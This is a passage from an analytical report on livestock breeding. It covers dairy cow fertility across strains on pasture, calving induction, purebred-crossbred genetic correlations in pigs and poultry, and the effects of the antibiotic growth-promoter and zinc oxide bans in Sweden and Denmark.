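The modern New Zealand cows produced 52 kg more milk solids than the North American cows at every feeding level. More feed raised body condition in both New Zealand strains, but the North American cows stayed thin no matter how much feed they got.

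The North American cows resumed ovulation 4 days earlier than the 1970s strain and 10 days earlier than the modern local strain, so their problem came later in the cycle. *A comparison of reproductive performance and physiology of three genotypes*, a doctoral thesis from the same trial, offers a partial explanation. After a first insemination had failed, the corpus luteum, the structure on the ovary that sustains a pregnancy, broke down at more variable times in the North American cows. In some it broke down before a cow's body would recognise an embryo. The thesis followed the cows to the end of their second lactation and found no difference between strains in final pregnancy rates. Many of the North American cows could evidently conceive, but too late for a seasonal herd.

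The comparison between the two New Zealand strains is more important for judging whether selection for yield has to damage fertility. The modern strain gave more milk than the 1970s strain and got in calf just as readily on the same pastures, although its cows were half a point lower in body condition score and started ovulating about six days later. Fertility probably held up because New Zealand farmers kept culling cows that failed to get in calf during the breeding season, so selection against infertility continued alongside selection for milk.

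The trial shows that modern North American Holsteins were poorly suited to grazing, but it does not show when the strain became so, because it included no North American cows from the 1970s.

### Whether extra feed restores fertility

*The effect of strain of Holstein-Friesian cow and feeding system* (Horan, Mee and colleagues, 2004) describes an Irish trial of three strains: North American cows selected for high production, North American cows selected for durability (fertility and survival), and New Zealand cows. The researchers divided each strain among three grazing systems: the research farm's standard system, one with more concentrate feed, and one with more cows on the same land. The New Zealand cows had a higher six-week pregnancy rate than the high-production cows. Feeding system had no significant effect on reproduction, which suggests that the high-production cows' lower pregnancy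 rate was not simply due to underfeeding.

A companion paper, *The effect of strain of Holstein-Friesian dairy cow and pasture-based system*, reports a herd of 99 cows in the first year and 117 in each of the next two. Each feeding system therefore had at most 111 cow-years of data, and pregnancy rates in two systems would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The trial could have missed a modest benefit from concentrate, although it rules out a large one.

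Burke and Verkerk suggest why the benefit would be small. Cows of high genetic merit turn much of any extra energy in early lactation into milk, which leaves little to rebuild body reserves. In their account, improving a thin cow's diet works better in the dry period before calving, when she isn't producing milk.

The trials fed their cows differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kolver's. Kolver's mixed ration, which halved the share of North American cows that failed to conceive, replaced grazing altogether, whereas the Irish cows got extra concentrate on top of grass. Together the trials suggest that a few kilograms of concentrate won't make up for a poorly adapted strain, but that a complete change of feeding system partly will. Even on the mixed ration, 29% of the North American cows were not in calf, against 14% of the local cows.

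### Hormones that keep cows on schedule

Farmers can also use drugs to keep less fertile cows in the herd. From the early 1970s, many New Zealand farmers injected cows that had conceived late to induce them to calve early, with the rest of the herd. The calves were premature, and farmers often had to kill them. Burke and Verkerk report that farmers induced 7 to 12% of the national herd each year at the practice's peak in the 1990s. Induced cows gave 8% less milk than cows that calved naturally, and slightly fewer of them became pregnant again, but inducing a cow was still more profitable than letting her calve very late.

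Induction let a cow that had taken too long to conceive start the next season on time, but it did not make her more fertile. She could stay in the herd, where she might leave daughters. In a survey that Burke and Verkerk cite, farmers said that inductions "mask systemic problems". Those problems were not all genetic. Pangborn, Trafford and Woodford, in *Dairy Farming with Reduced Inductions*, write that induction sometimes "covers for bad husbandry practices", and list thin cows, poor heat detection and long walks to the milking shed alongside cows bred to put milk before reproduction. A high induction rate shows that a herd conceives too slowly for its calving calendar, but finding out how far genes are responsible requires comparing strains.

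New Zealand farmers also use progesterone, a hormone of the normal cycle, to get cows cycling if they are not already doing so when mating begins. In field trials, farmers inseminated 93% of treated cows within 28 days, compared with 70% of untreated ones. But Burke and Verkerk report that treatment improved neither the six-week in-calf rate nor the final empty rate (the share of cows not pregnant when mating ends). They warn that a herd whose underlying problem goes untreated will need the drugs again every year.

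Timed insemination is the more important hormonal support in North American confinement herds. According to research that Burke and Verkerk cite, farmers detect less than half of all heats in high-yielding cows under intensive management, compared with 84% in the New Zealand strain trial. One reason may be that high-yielding cows clear oestrogen from the blood faster and so show weaker signs of heat. In the common Ovsynch programme, one hormone injection makes the cow ovulate and form a corpus luteum, a second a week later breaks it down, and a third triggers ovulation at a known time for insemination. Breeders can draw the wrong conclusions from treated cows' records, as happened in Oliveira Junior and colleagues' simulation.

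### After induction ended

New Zealand phased out routine calving induction, mainly because of concerns about animal welfare and the risk to export markets. The industry first set voluntary targets, then capped inductions at 8% of each herd for the 2011–12 season and 4% for the next. Rural News Group (2013) reported 132,778 inductions in 2011 and figures implying about 85,000 in 2012. The industry banned routine induction from 2015. Earlier counts are less certain because Compton and McDougall found that farmers under-reported inductions to the national database.

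If induction had been hiding a severe fertility problem, in-calf rates should have fallen sharply after the ban and stayed low. *New Zealand Dairy Statistics 2024-25* (2025), by DairyNZ and LIC, the country's main dairy breeding company, reports that the average six-week in-calf rate fell from 67.8% in the 2012–13 mating season to 66.8% in 2014–15, before the ban, and to 65.8% in 2016–17. By 2019–20 it was back at 67.8%. The average interval between calvings rose from 368.4 days in 2014–15 to 370.9 in 2016–17 and returned to 368.6 a year later. The interval makes fertility look better than it was, because it leaves out every cow that failed to calve again.

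Half of the fall in the in-calf rate came before the ban, and LIC links the decline to a slump in dairy income that led farmers to cut spending. LIC puts the empty rate at 16.4% in 2016, the worst year, and 15.6% in 2019. Ending induction may therefore have done some temporary harm, but that harm can't be isolated in the national figures.

Farmers also made other changes as they stopped using the drug. They had years to prepare, and advisers urged them to improve cows' body condition and cull those that calved late. Many now use semen from bulls whose calves have a short gestation, which partly replaces induction by bringing the next calving forward without making the cow conceive any sooner.

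Pangborn and colleagues show the process in more detail on one farm, the Lincoln University Dairy Farm, with records for the eight seasons after it stopped inducing in 2003–04. In the first season, 17% of its cows ended the season empty, and the farm treated 36.7% of the herd for failure to cycle. The empty rate rose to 20.5% a year later. By 2010–11 the farm treated no cows for failure to cycle, 13% were empty, and the six-week in-calf rate had reached 72%, up from 65% in 2005–06. To do this without induction, the farm had to rear extra heifers to replace the empty cows, which made the cost of infertility visible.

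### How much of the recovery is genetic

New Zealand's in-calf rate has since reached new highs. LIC's *National reproductive performance reaches new high* gives 70.4% for the 2025–26 season, with 14.7% of cows not in calf. By then, New Zealand had included fertility in its national breeding index for about two decades, so better genes would be a natural explanation.

The breeding values suggest otherwise. LIC and DairyNZ express fertility as the percentage of cows that calve in the first 42 days of the season, relative to cows born in 2005. Cows born in 2022 average only 0.9 points above that base. Jerseys are at +3.8 and Holstein-Friesians at −0.6. Over roughly the same period, from 2009–10 to 2024–25, the observed six-week in-calf rate rose 6.5 points, from 63.5% to 70.0%.

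Crossbreeding accounts for a little more. Friesian–Jersey crosses grew from about 40% to 63% of the cows with recorded calving intervals, and DairyNZ estimates that a first cross has an in-calf rate about 3.4 points higher than expected from its parents' breeds. Multiplying that gain by the increase in crosses gives less than one point for the national herd. Some of the rise in the in-calf rate may not be real, since the number of herds behind the average grew from 712 to 4,884 and the calculation changed twice. Most of the rest presumably comes from management. Genetic fertility has stopped falling, but the record in-calf rate doesn't show that it has risen much.

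Ireland has tested the effect of genetics directly. According to Teagasc, the state agricultural research agency, the country replaced an index based on milk production with the Economic Breeding Index, which ranks cattle by expected profit and gives weight to fertility. In 2013 Teagasc set up a herd to compare elite cows on this index with cows of national average merit, all on pasture. Agriland reported early six-week in-calf rates of 73% for the elite cows and 58% for the average ones, and the Irish Farmers Journal later reported 79% and 58%. At the same number of cows per hectare, the elite group also produced more milk solids, 1,259 kg per hectare against 1,220 kg.

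Both groups were on the same farm, so better management can't explain the gap. It is about as wide as the gap between the New Zealand and North American strains, but here it separates cows of one breed in one country. The elite cows came from the very top of the national ranking, so the result shows what selection can achieve rather than what the average Irish herd has gained so far.

Teagasc saw the New Zealand pattern again when it added Jerseys to the same herd. Some came from Denmark, where cows generally live indoors on a mixed ration, and others from New Zealand embryos. The New Zealand Jerseys produced more milk solids and were more fertile than the Danish ones. Danish cows made up about 40% of the Jersey group in its first two years but only about 20% later, because so many did not last in the grazing system. A second trial, with 66 cows of each of three genetic types, now compares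 elite and average cows at three stocking rates.

US Holsteins' average breeding value for daughter pregnancy rate, the main US fertility trait, fell for decades but has partly recovered since the United States began evaluating the trait in the early 2000s. Timed insemination spread over the same years, so higher pregnancy rates in American herds don't alone show how much of the improvement is genetic.

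### American bulls in the New Zealand rankings

Some breeders reject the idea that North American cattle are unsuited to grass. World Wide Sires' *Is There Such a Thing as a Grazing Genotype* cites Icarus, a Wisconsin bull that by March 2023 had led New Zealand's ranking of proven bulls for six months. The company sells American semen, so it has an interest in the answer, but the ranking comes from New Zealand's own evaluation.

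Icarus's top ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bull can lead the list and still have daughters that struggle to calve on schedule. New Zealand ranks bulls on Breeding Worth, a dollar figure that adds up the value of many traits. Icarus scored +385 overall, but its breeding value for fertility was −4.1. Each point of fertility is worth NZ$5.90 in the 2025 index, so a deficit of that size lowers a bull's score by only about NZ$24, which high yields of fat and protein can easily outweigh.

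Another of the company's bulls, Sport, had a fertility breeding value of +4.6 in New Zealand, from a proof that included 242 milking daughters. American evaluations had also rated Sport above average for fertility and Icarus below it. Two bulls are far too few to establish how well fertility rankings in one country predict those in the other, but Sport's result does show that the North American population contains genes for good fertility on grass. The Irish trial is consistent with this, since the clearest deficit there was in the North American strain selected for production, and the durability strain did not differ significantly from the New Zealand cows in six-week pregnancy rate.

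The strain trials compared averages, which reflect what North American breeders selected for at the time. The traits World Wide Sires now looks for in a grazing bull include moderate milk yield, high daughter fertility and good body condition, much the same traits that set the New Zealand cows apart in the trials. The doctoral thesis from the New Zealand trial found no reason to avoid overseas bulls, provided that farmers wait for proof from daughters in New Zealand before using them widely.

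## Pigs and poultry selected on protected farms and raised on ordinary ones

A dairy bull's daughters live on ordinary farms, so their records eventually reveal whether he was a poor choice of sire. Pig and poultry companies, by contrast, select animals mostly on their own farms, which are far better protected from disease than the farms where most of the animals' descendants will live.

### The breeding pyramid

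Breeders describe the industry as a pyramid. The nucleus, at the top, is the protected farm where a company keeps and selects its purebred lines. Multiplier farms multiply these lines and cross them, and commercial farms at the bottom raise the crossbred offspring for slaughter. A company can select one line for growth and another for the number of eggs or piglets, then cross the two. Crossbred animals also tend to be more vigorous than their purebred parents. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), staff of the poultry breeding company Aviagen, explain in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* that a commercial bird typically combines three or four pure lines, and that it takes about four years to get from the selected birds to the ones on farms.

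A nucleus has to stay free of disease because it could spread an infection to farms worldwide, and an outbreak could wipe out an irreplaceable line. Large companies typically keep their purebred chickens free of salmonella, mycoplasma, avian influenza and Newcastle disease, all of which remain problems in many commercial flocks (Chu, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2019, *Use of genomic information to exploit genotype-by-environment interactions for body weight*).

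The company therefore cannot see how well its candidates tolerate disease. In the nucleus, a chick that would die of an infection on an ordinary farm can look as healthy as a sister that the infection would barely affect. If the susceptible chick grows slightly faster, the company will choose it. The company cannot send both chicks to an ordinary farm to find out which is susceptible, because its biosecurity rules would not let them return.

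### Broiler siblings in two kinds of housing

What a company can do is send the candidates' brothers and sisters. Chu and colleagues analysed such a test by the breeding company Cobb-Vantress, which supplied the data and employed some of the researchers. The company split each family of purebred broiler chicks between its biosecure housing and housing typical of commercial farms in Western countries. After the removal of faulty records, there were 54,757 birds in the biosecure housing and 15,412 in the commercial housing, from 319 fathers and 1,528 mothers. All parents of the next generation came from the biosecure group. The figures for males at five weeks show how far conditions differed:

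| Males at five weeks | Biosecure housing | Commercial housing |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 2,183 g | 1,735 g |
| Standard deviation of weight | 213 g | 302 g |
| Heritability of weight | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Birds in commercial housing were a fifth lighter than birds in the nucleus and much less uniform. The genetic correlation between weights in the two environments was 0.54 at five weeks and 0.48 at six, far below the 0.8 at which breeders start recording relatives in both. Genetic variance was more than twice as large in commercial housing, so much of the difference between good and bad families did not show in the nucleus.

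Falconer's ratio, applied to the five-week figures, implies that selecting on weight in the nucleus improves commercial weight a little under half as much as equally intense selection on commercial weight would. But the correlation is still positive, so birds selected in the nucleus should have offspring that grow faster on ordinary farms too. The data cover only about two and a half generations and do not show whether the birds' ability to cope with commercial housing was declining. They also can't isolate the effect of disease, because the two kinds of housing may differ in feed and litter as well as hygiene.

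Other estimates for chickens are similar or somewhat higher. Chu and colleagues cite a study of four purebred broiler lines with correlations of 0.46, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.69. Two other studies found 0.74 to 0.76, one in slow-growing broilers and the other in indigenous chickens kept at a breeding station and in villages. Their estimates may be slightly too high, because the studies had few records and did not separate the mother's influence on her chicks from the effect of the chicks' genes. *Selective genotyping strategies for a sib test scheme* (De Hollander, Breen and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.59 in later generations of Cobb birds. Neeteson and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.7 for body weight in Aviagen's broilers and 0.7 to 0.88 in its turkeys. For survival, the range is about 0.45 to 0.9 in both species.

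Much of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the birds. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly nucleus performance predicts commercial performance, although low correlations help justify what Cobb and Aviagen spend on testing siblings in commercial conditions.

### Why crossing lowers the correlation

Pig researchers more often compare purebred animals in the nucleus with their crossbred relatives on commercial farms. In a 2017 review, Wientjes and Calus collected 201 estimates of this purebred-crossbred correlation from 27 studies. The average was 0.63, and half the estimates were between 0.45 and 0.87, according to Wageningen University & Research's *The purebred-crossbred correlation shows that crossbred information is important*. The averages for growth, feed, fertility and meat traits were all around 0.6. *Genotyping and phenotyping strategies for genetic improvement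 of meat quality* reports that individual estimates range from 0.47 to 0.99 for growth and from −0.22 to 1.00 for meat quality.

Published forecasts of genetic progress can overlook this gap. Dekkers (2025), in *Opportunities to improve environmental sustainability of pork production through genetics*, describes a prediction that ten generations of selection would cut the cost of producing crossbred pigs by 20.5%. The prediction assumes a correlation of 1 between purebred and crossbred performance. If the true correlation were near the review's average, the improvement in crossbred pigs would be roughly two-thirds as large.

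Crossing lowers the correlation even when all the animals live on the same farm, so the nucleus's protection does not explain the whole gap. Suppose that pigs with one or two copies of a gene variant grow 10 g a day faster than pigs with none. In a sire line where only half the copies of the gene are that variant, choosing pigs that carry it makes the line grow faster. But if every sow in the dam line has two copies of the variant, each crossbred piglet inherits one from its mother, and a second from its father adds nothing, so this selection does not make the crossbred pigs grow faster.

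This is an example of a non-additive effect, meaning that the effect of one gene copy depends on which others the animal has. Duenk, Bijma and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the purebred-crossbred genetic correlation from the genetic variance components*, explain that when such effects exist, the correlation falls partly because the parental lines carry gene variants at different frequencies. Calus, Bos and colleagues (2020) split the correlation into three factors in *The purebred-crossbred correlation in broilers and layers*:

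purebred-crossbred correlation = r_background × r_environment × r_measurement

The factors are the correlations due to differences in genetic background, environment and how people measure the trait. If the correlations for genetic background and environment are both 0.8 and the measurements are identical, the overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to the average in pigs. According to Wageningen University & Research, environment appeared to contribute less than genetic background in the pig review.

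The effect of crossing is easier to see when purebred and crossbred animals share an environment, as Danish Duroc pigs and their three-way crosses did in one study. *Correction to: A bivariate genomic model with additive, dominance and inbreeding depression effects* gives the study's revised purebred-crossbred correlations as 0.97 for backfat and 0.76 for daily growth, so crossing alone can bring the correlation for growth below 0.8. Crossing does not affect the Cobb comparison, because the birds in both kinds of housing were purebred siblings. That makes it better evidence about environment than most of the pig studies.

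### A barn seeded with disease

To observe disease resilience directly, Canadian researchers built a barn in Quebec where pigs were sure to get sick. Cheng, Lim and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Genetic analysis of disease resilience of wean-to-finish pigs*. In 2015 the researchers brought in pigs naturally infected with several viruses and bacteria common in the industry. Every three weeks, one of seven breeding companies supplied 60 or 75 healthy, newly weaned crossbred males. These spent about 19 days in quarantine, 27 in the infected nursery and then 100 in the finishing barn. Each new batch shared the nursery with the previous one for a week, long enough to catch its infections.

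Disease severity varied between batches and pens, so Cheng and colleagues could compare related crossbred pigs under light and heavy disease. Genetic correlations for growth and for the number of veterinary treatments were high between similar levels of disease but low between light and heavy disease. All 3,205 pigs were crosses of the same two breeds, so a difference between purebreds and crossbreds can't explain the low correlations.

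In *Daily feed intake patterns of purebred nucleus boars as genetic indicators*, Madad, Harding and colleagues (2025) linked records of 27,880 purebred nucleus boars to records of about 1,800 of their crossbred relatives. The boars came from five Landrace and Large White populations belonging to two companies. Of the crossbred pigs, 28% from one company and 17% from the other died in the infected nursery or the finishing barn.

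The boars' growth in the nucleus had an average genetic correlation of only 0.37 with their relatives' growth in the finishing barn, and the correlation for feed intake was 0.50. Crossing accounts for part of the shortfall from 1. If it reduced the growth correlation to 0.76, as in the Danish pigs, the environment and any differences in measurement would have to multiply that by about 0.49 to give 0.37. This calculation is rough because it combines different breeds and the estimates for the five populations varied widely, but it agrees well with the figures for Cobb's broilers.

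Growth at other stages also suggests that disease matters. The boars' growth correlated at 0.43 with the crossbred pigs' growth in quarantine, before exposure to the barn's infections, and at 0.21 with their growth in the infected nursery. Even the higher correlation is far from 1, partly because the quarantined piglets were much younger than the boars on test.

Madad and colleagues also hoped to find a sign of disease resilience that companies could measure without infecting pigs. Electronic feeders in the nucleus already record how much each boar eats every day. Earlier studies in the challenge barn had found that pigs that ate more erratically tended to come from families whose members needed more treatment and died more often. An earlier, smaller study had also linked erratic eating by nucleus boars to more deaths among their offspring in a disease trial.

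The larger data set did not confirm this. The genetic correlations between three measures of the boars' feeding patterns and their relatives' growth, treatments and deaths in the barn varied greatly between populations and averaged close to zero. If anything, boars that ate more erratically had relatives that needed fewer treatments across the whole challenge. Erratic eating in the nucleus also had a strong genetic association with fast growth and high feed intake, so it may have reflected a large appetite more than fragility. Madad and colleagues concluded that companies should not yet select on these measures, although others, such as the time pigs spend eating, might work better.

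One likely reason for the failure is that boars in a healthy nucleus herd rarely lose enough appetite to show how they would cope with illness, so a company can collect millions of feeding records there and learn little about disease.

### Sows before and during an outbreak

The challenge barn is deliberately severe, but natural outbreaks provide a similar test on working farms. Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) is a viral disease that kills many piglets before birth or soon after it. De Oliveira, Dunkelberger and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of reproductive performance across Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome (PRRS) outbreak*, studied 13,600 purebred and 11,316 crossbred sows on four multiplier farms of the breeding company Topigs Norsvin, some of whose staff took part in the research. Each farm had one outbreak, lasting between three and five and a half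 months. Comparing litters from before, during and after it gave these genetic correlations in purebred sows:

| Trait | Before and during | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All piglets born, alive or dead | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Piglets born alive | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Piglets weaned | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Share of live-born piglets weaned | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The outbreak had little effect on the total number born, which includes dead piglets, and families ranked almost the same on this trait as they did in healthy conditions. The correlations between healthy and outbreak performance were lower for traits that depend on keeping piglets alive. The lowest correlation may be unreliable, because piglet survival has a low heritability and the farms moved piglets between sows without keeping full records. For most traits, selection in healthy conditions should still improve performance during an outbreak, though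 less than selection using outbreak records would.

De Oliveira and colleagues also found that only about 20% of the animals ranked in the top 10% for piglets born alive before the outbreak were still in the top 10% during it. This figure overstates the effect of the disease. For total piglets born, only 42% of the top animals kept their place even though the genetic correlation between the two periods was 0.99, so much of the change in ranking must come from errors in the estimated breeding values.

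Several traits on these farms had purebred-crossbred correlations above 0.9, including 0.92 for piglets born alive. Two farms housed both kinds of sow, which probably raised the correlations. Crossing therefore seems to matter less for litter size in these sows than for growth in the Danish pigs. Even when the correlation is high, a weakness can barely show in purebred animals. *Genetic parameters for pelvic organ prolapse in purebred and crossbred sows* found a correlation of 0.83 for prolapse, in which internal organs slip out of place, but nearly three times as much genetic variance in crossbred sows as in purebred ones.

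### Bringing ordinary farms into selection

A breeder can respond by regularly testing siblings on ordinary farms, as Cobb does. Each bird sent away provides information about its family but can no longer be selected for breeding. Chu, Alemu and colleagues (2018) simulated this trade-off in *Benefits of testing in both bio-secure and production environments*. In each round of selection, 16 roosters and 160 hens produced 1,280 chicks, and the breeder sent 0, 15, 30 or 45% of them to commercial housing. The breeder genotyped all the chicks, reading thousands of DNA markers to measure how closely each candidate was related to the birds tested elsewhere.

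When the genetic correlation between environments was 0.5, testing siblings raised the gain in commercial performance from 0.116 to 0.199 genetic standard deviations per round, an increase of about 70%. At a correlation of 0.7, the gain rose from 0.164 to 0.200. At 0.9, testing siblings gave no benefit, and sending away 45% of the birds reduced progress. Sending away 30% gave the best overall balance. It lowered selection intensity by about 6%, but with a correlation of 0.5 and a heritability of 0.25 it raised the accuracy of the estimated breeding values from 0.37 to 0.78. The simulation considered a single trait and assumed that the breeder knew its genetic variances exactly, so a real programme would probably gain less.

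Cobb followed that advice and placed about 30% of its chicks in commercial housing, according to de Hollander and colleagues, who used the company's records to look for savings on genotyping. Genotyping a random quarter of the commercial birds gave breeding values that had a correlation of 0.91 with those from genotyping all of them. Choosing the heaviest and lightest birds instead raised the correlation to 0.94 but exaggerated the differences between candidates. Using family trees alone gave a correlation of 0.83.

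Because the siblings are purebred, this test still misses the effects of crossing. The company can instead record and genotype the crossbred animals that farmers raise. Wientjes, Bijma and Calus (2020) point out in *Optimizing genomic reference populations to improve crossbred performance* that these animals express the trait the breeder wants to improve but are less closely related to the selection candidates, so each record provides less information about the candidates. The Poultry Site's *How can genomic selection be optimized for crossbreeding in pig and poultry* (2021) reports that crossbred data may be better than purebred data only when the purebred-crossbred correlation is below about 0.8. Genotyping is expensive, and Madad and colleagues add that disease records are hard to collect on commercial farms because someone has to identify and follow each pig. Recording deaths and treatments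 may still be worth the effort, since a nucleus without the disease can't provide those records.

Companies must also decide how much weight to give each environment. The simulated breeder selected only for commercial performance and used nucleus records to predict it. Aviagen looks for families that do well in both environments. Neeteson and colleagues report that the company has tested siblings of its broilers in less hygienic housing since 2000, and siblings of its turkeys since 2010. Selecting for both should favour birds that cope with varied farms, but should also reject some families that excel in poor conditions and are ordinary in good ones.

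Neeteson and colleagues credit the policy with a "dramatic effect" on robustness and cite yearly improvements of 0.2 to 1.0% in broiler survival. Better management on farms also improves survival. Isolating the policy's effect would require using the same ordinary housing to raise both Aviagen's birds and a line selected only in the nucleus.

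## What antibiotic and zinc oxide bans revealed

The researchers in Quebec had to build an infected barn to see how pigs cope with disease. National drug bans offer another way to see this, because they withdraw drugs from every farm in a country at once. In 1986 Sweden banned growth promoters, antibiotics that farmers feed continuously at low doses to healthy animals to improve growth. Danish farmers gave them up in 1998 and 1999. In June 2022 the European Union banned medicinal zinc oxide, which many pig farmers had come to rely on after losing growth promoters.

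### Why weaning is the weak point

Danish farmers used to feed growth promoters from weaning until about four weeks before slaughter, at no more than 50 grams per tonne of feed. Scientists still don't fully understand how such small amounts speed growth. The promoters worked partly by preventing disease, since some doses were close to those that stop gut infections in trials.

Piglets need this protection most just after weaning, when they lose their mother's milk and must live on solid feed. According to Ng’ang’a et al. (2025), this change inflames the gut, damages its barrier and depresses immunity. *E. coli* and other bacteria then cause post-weaning diarrhoea, which slows growth and can kill. Zinc oxide at 2,000 to 3,000 grams per tonne of feed also reduces this diarrhoea. *Effects of different doses and preparations of zinc oxide in weanling piglets* cites experiments in which high doses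 of zinc and growth promoters had similar effects on growth, diarrhoea and gut bacteria.

The farmer decides when to wean, and earlier weaning lets the sow become pregnant again sooner. *Swine enteric colibacillosis* reports that producers have managed to wean early with little gut disease. A drug that makes this possible may be preventing disease that early weaning would otherwise cause, in which case pigs of any breed might need it.

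### Sweden after 1986

Wierup (2001), in *The Swedish Experience of the 1986 Year Ban of Antimicrobial Growth Promoters*, reports no harm to the health of beef cattle, turkeys, or pigs being fattened for slaughter. Newly weaned piglets did much worse. Farmers turned to feed containing antibiotics at full treatment doses, and up to 75% of the pigs received it over the next four years.

Antibiotic use then halved by 1993, which Wierup attributes to better management, and kept falling as farmers added zinc oxide to the feed. Farmers later cut zinc use as well, by 90% between 1994 and 1998. By 1998–99, only 5% of the herds producing weaned piglets used medicated feed and 17% used zinc.

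*Balanced pig diets overcome effects of Swedes GPban* (Buss, 1997) reports a talk by Leif Göransson of the Swedish Pig Centre, who said post-weaning diarrhoea had doubled after the ban. He thought producers had grown used to solving problems with antibiotics and "forgot about management and breeding". Almost all the remedies in the talk were management changes. Farmers fed less protein and more soluble fibre, restricted feed for the first week to ten days after weaning, and emptied each building completely before bringing in the next batch. Swedish law already forbade weaning before four weeks.

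Such changes can work within months, whereas changes to breeding programmes take years to reach ordinary farms, so the early recovery owed little to better genes. It doesn't show that the genes were sound either, because careful diets and clean buildings also support the animals.

### Denmark after 1998

Denmark's ban is better documented. Farmers stopped giving growth promoters to broilers, cattle and pigs over 35 kg in early 1998, and to weaners (pigs between weaning and about 35 kg) by the end of 1999. WHO's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003), a review by an expert panel of the World Health Organization, gives these figures for weaners:

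| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily growth (1995–98 and 1999–2001) | 422 g | 411 g |
| Mortality (same years) | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Age at 30 kg (same years) | 82.7 days | 85.4 days |
| Diarrhoea treatments per pig per month (six months either side) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The ban did little harm to older pigs. Treatments for diarrhoea also rose among them, but returned to their previous level within a year. Their mortality rose slightly and their growth improved by 6%, both in line with trends that had begun before the ban.

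Genetic gains hid part of the ban's negative effect on pig growth. Pigs reached 100 kg at 171.5 days in 2001, 2.4 days sooner than in 1997. But WHO reports that, based on past progress in breeding and technology, they should have reached that weight at 169.9 days.

The 2.6% drop in weaner growth is also smaller than expected from five Danish trials, in which growth promoters had raised growth by an average of 10.8%. The panel suggested that the drugs may have raised growth less on ordinary farms than in trials, or that farmers made up for losing them by treating more pigs, tightening hygiene and changing feed. If farmers did compensate, the national figures understate how much the pigs had depended on growth promoters.

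Researchers compared treatment records from each of 68 Danish farms before and after the farm stopped feeding growth promoters to weaners. The odds that a farm treated any pigs for diarrhoea on a given day rose by a factor of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.8). The median farm treated for diarrhoea on 17% of days after the change, and for such a farm an odds ratio of 2.5 implies about 8% before. Farmers also treated a larger share of their pigs on treatment days, so the researchers estimated that the overall risk of treatment rose about fourfold. Treatment for pneumonia, arthritis and other conditions did not change.

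Farms varied widely around this average. About half the farms treated for diarrhoea on more days and gave drugs to more pigs each time, while seven of the 68 did neither. None of the 25 management features the researchers tested explained which farms had trouble, though with so few farms the study could easily have missed one.

Treatment records also reflect farmers' decisions. The number of treatment days rose gradually and was not clearly higher until the fourth month, as one would expect if infection was building up in the barns. But the share of pigs treated on those days rose immediately, and the researchers thought farmers and vets might have become quicker to medicate.

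### Two verdicts on the Danish ban

Casewell and colleagues (2003) warned that the European bans had increased disease in pigs, which in turn increased the use of treatment antibiotics that are important in human medicine. Danish figures support this in the short run, since tetracycline use in animals, mostly pigs, rose 2.4-fold between 1998 and 2001.

Aarestrup and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Changes in the use of antimicrobials* that the ban had not harmed productivity in the long term. Between 1992 and 2008, total antibiotic use per kilogram of Danish pig fell by more than half. Weaners and older pigs grew faster in 2008 than in 1992, and their death rates were similar in both years.

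Both papers can be right, because Casewell and colleagues looked at disease and treatment after withdrawal, while Aarestrup and colleagues counted all antibiotics, including the growth promoters themselves, over 16 years. The longer comparison is less useful for detecting masking. Breeders kept selecting for growth throughout, so faster growth in 2008 does not show how much fragility was hidden.

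By then, the pigs also had a new support in zinc oxide. Until 2004, Danish law limited zinc in pig feed to 250 grams per tonne. Zinc oxide use tripled between 2005 and 2011, to about 500 tonnes a year, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion* on reducing antibiotic use in farming.

### Chickens that kept another drug

The ban does not seem to have harmed Danish broilers. Their mortality was 4.1% before it and 4.0% after, their growth rate kept rising, and they needed 1% to 2% more feed per kilogram of growth. The main fear had been necrotic enteritis, a bacterial disease of the gut. Vets diagnosed it in 25 of 1,700 flocks in the first year, up from one or two a year, and farmers claimed only 15% of a fund the industry had set aside for losses.

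But the birds still received ionophores, drugs that control the gut parasite behind coccidiosis. Coccidiosis makes necrotic enteritis more likely, and ionophores may also suppress the bacterium directly. WHO cites experiments in which researchers replaced ionophores with a coccidiosis vaccine and severe outbreaks followed. Denmark had removed one of two overlapping protections, so the steady mortality of its broilers does not show how they would fare without either.

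The Public Health Agency of Sweden's *Sales of antibiotics in animals* reports that farmers treated only 30 of 3,715 broiler flocks with antibiotics in 2025. It adds that narasin, an ionophore, has been the most widely used drug against coccidiosis in broilers since the late 1980s. The antibiotic figures exclude ionophores because European rules class them as feed additives.

American rules count ionophores as antibiotics, which made the label "no antibiotics ever" much harder to keep. Tyson Foods, the largest US chicken producer, replaced it in 2023 with "no antibiotics important to human medicine", which permits ionophores. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A announced the same change in 2024. These changes suggest that ionophores are hard to do without in large-scale production. They provide little evidence about breeding, because coccidiosis also affects chickens not selected for growth.

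### Danish pork without antibiotics

A Danish pork programme similarly relied on a second support, zinc oxide. From 2015 to 2023, the meat company Danish Crown sold pork from pigs that had never received antibiotics. Nielsen (2024), in *Pigs raised without antibiotics (RWA) in Denmark*, explains that farmers tagged every piglet at birth and removed the tag if the pig needed treatment. They could still give weaners 3,000 grams of zinc oxide per tonne of feed.

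Weaners in the programme received about 75% less antibiotic than those in ordinary herds, partly because the programme attracted farms that already used less. On Nielsen's scale of treatment frequency, ordinary herds scored 8.1, participating herds 1.8, and herds that had yet to join or had left 5.0. By 2022, 72% of participating herds also vaccinated against the gut bacterium *Lawsonia*, compared with 16% of other herds.

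Growth was slightly lower in the programme, and 5.1% of weaners died, compared with a national average of 3.9%. The programme's mortality figure came from only nine weaner herds, and the difference was not statistically significant. In two herds, about a fifth of the pigs still alive at 12 weeks had needed antibiotics, even with zinc in their feed. Danish Crown ended the contracts in June 2023, a year after the zinc ban. Rearing the pigs cost about 10% more, and the company had sold less than 30% of them under the label, so weak demand may have influenced the decision more than the zinc ban did.

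### The end of medicinal zinc

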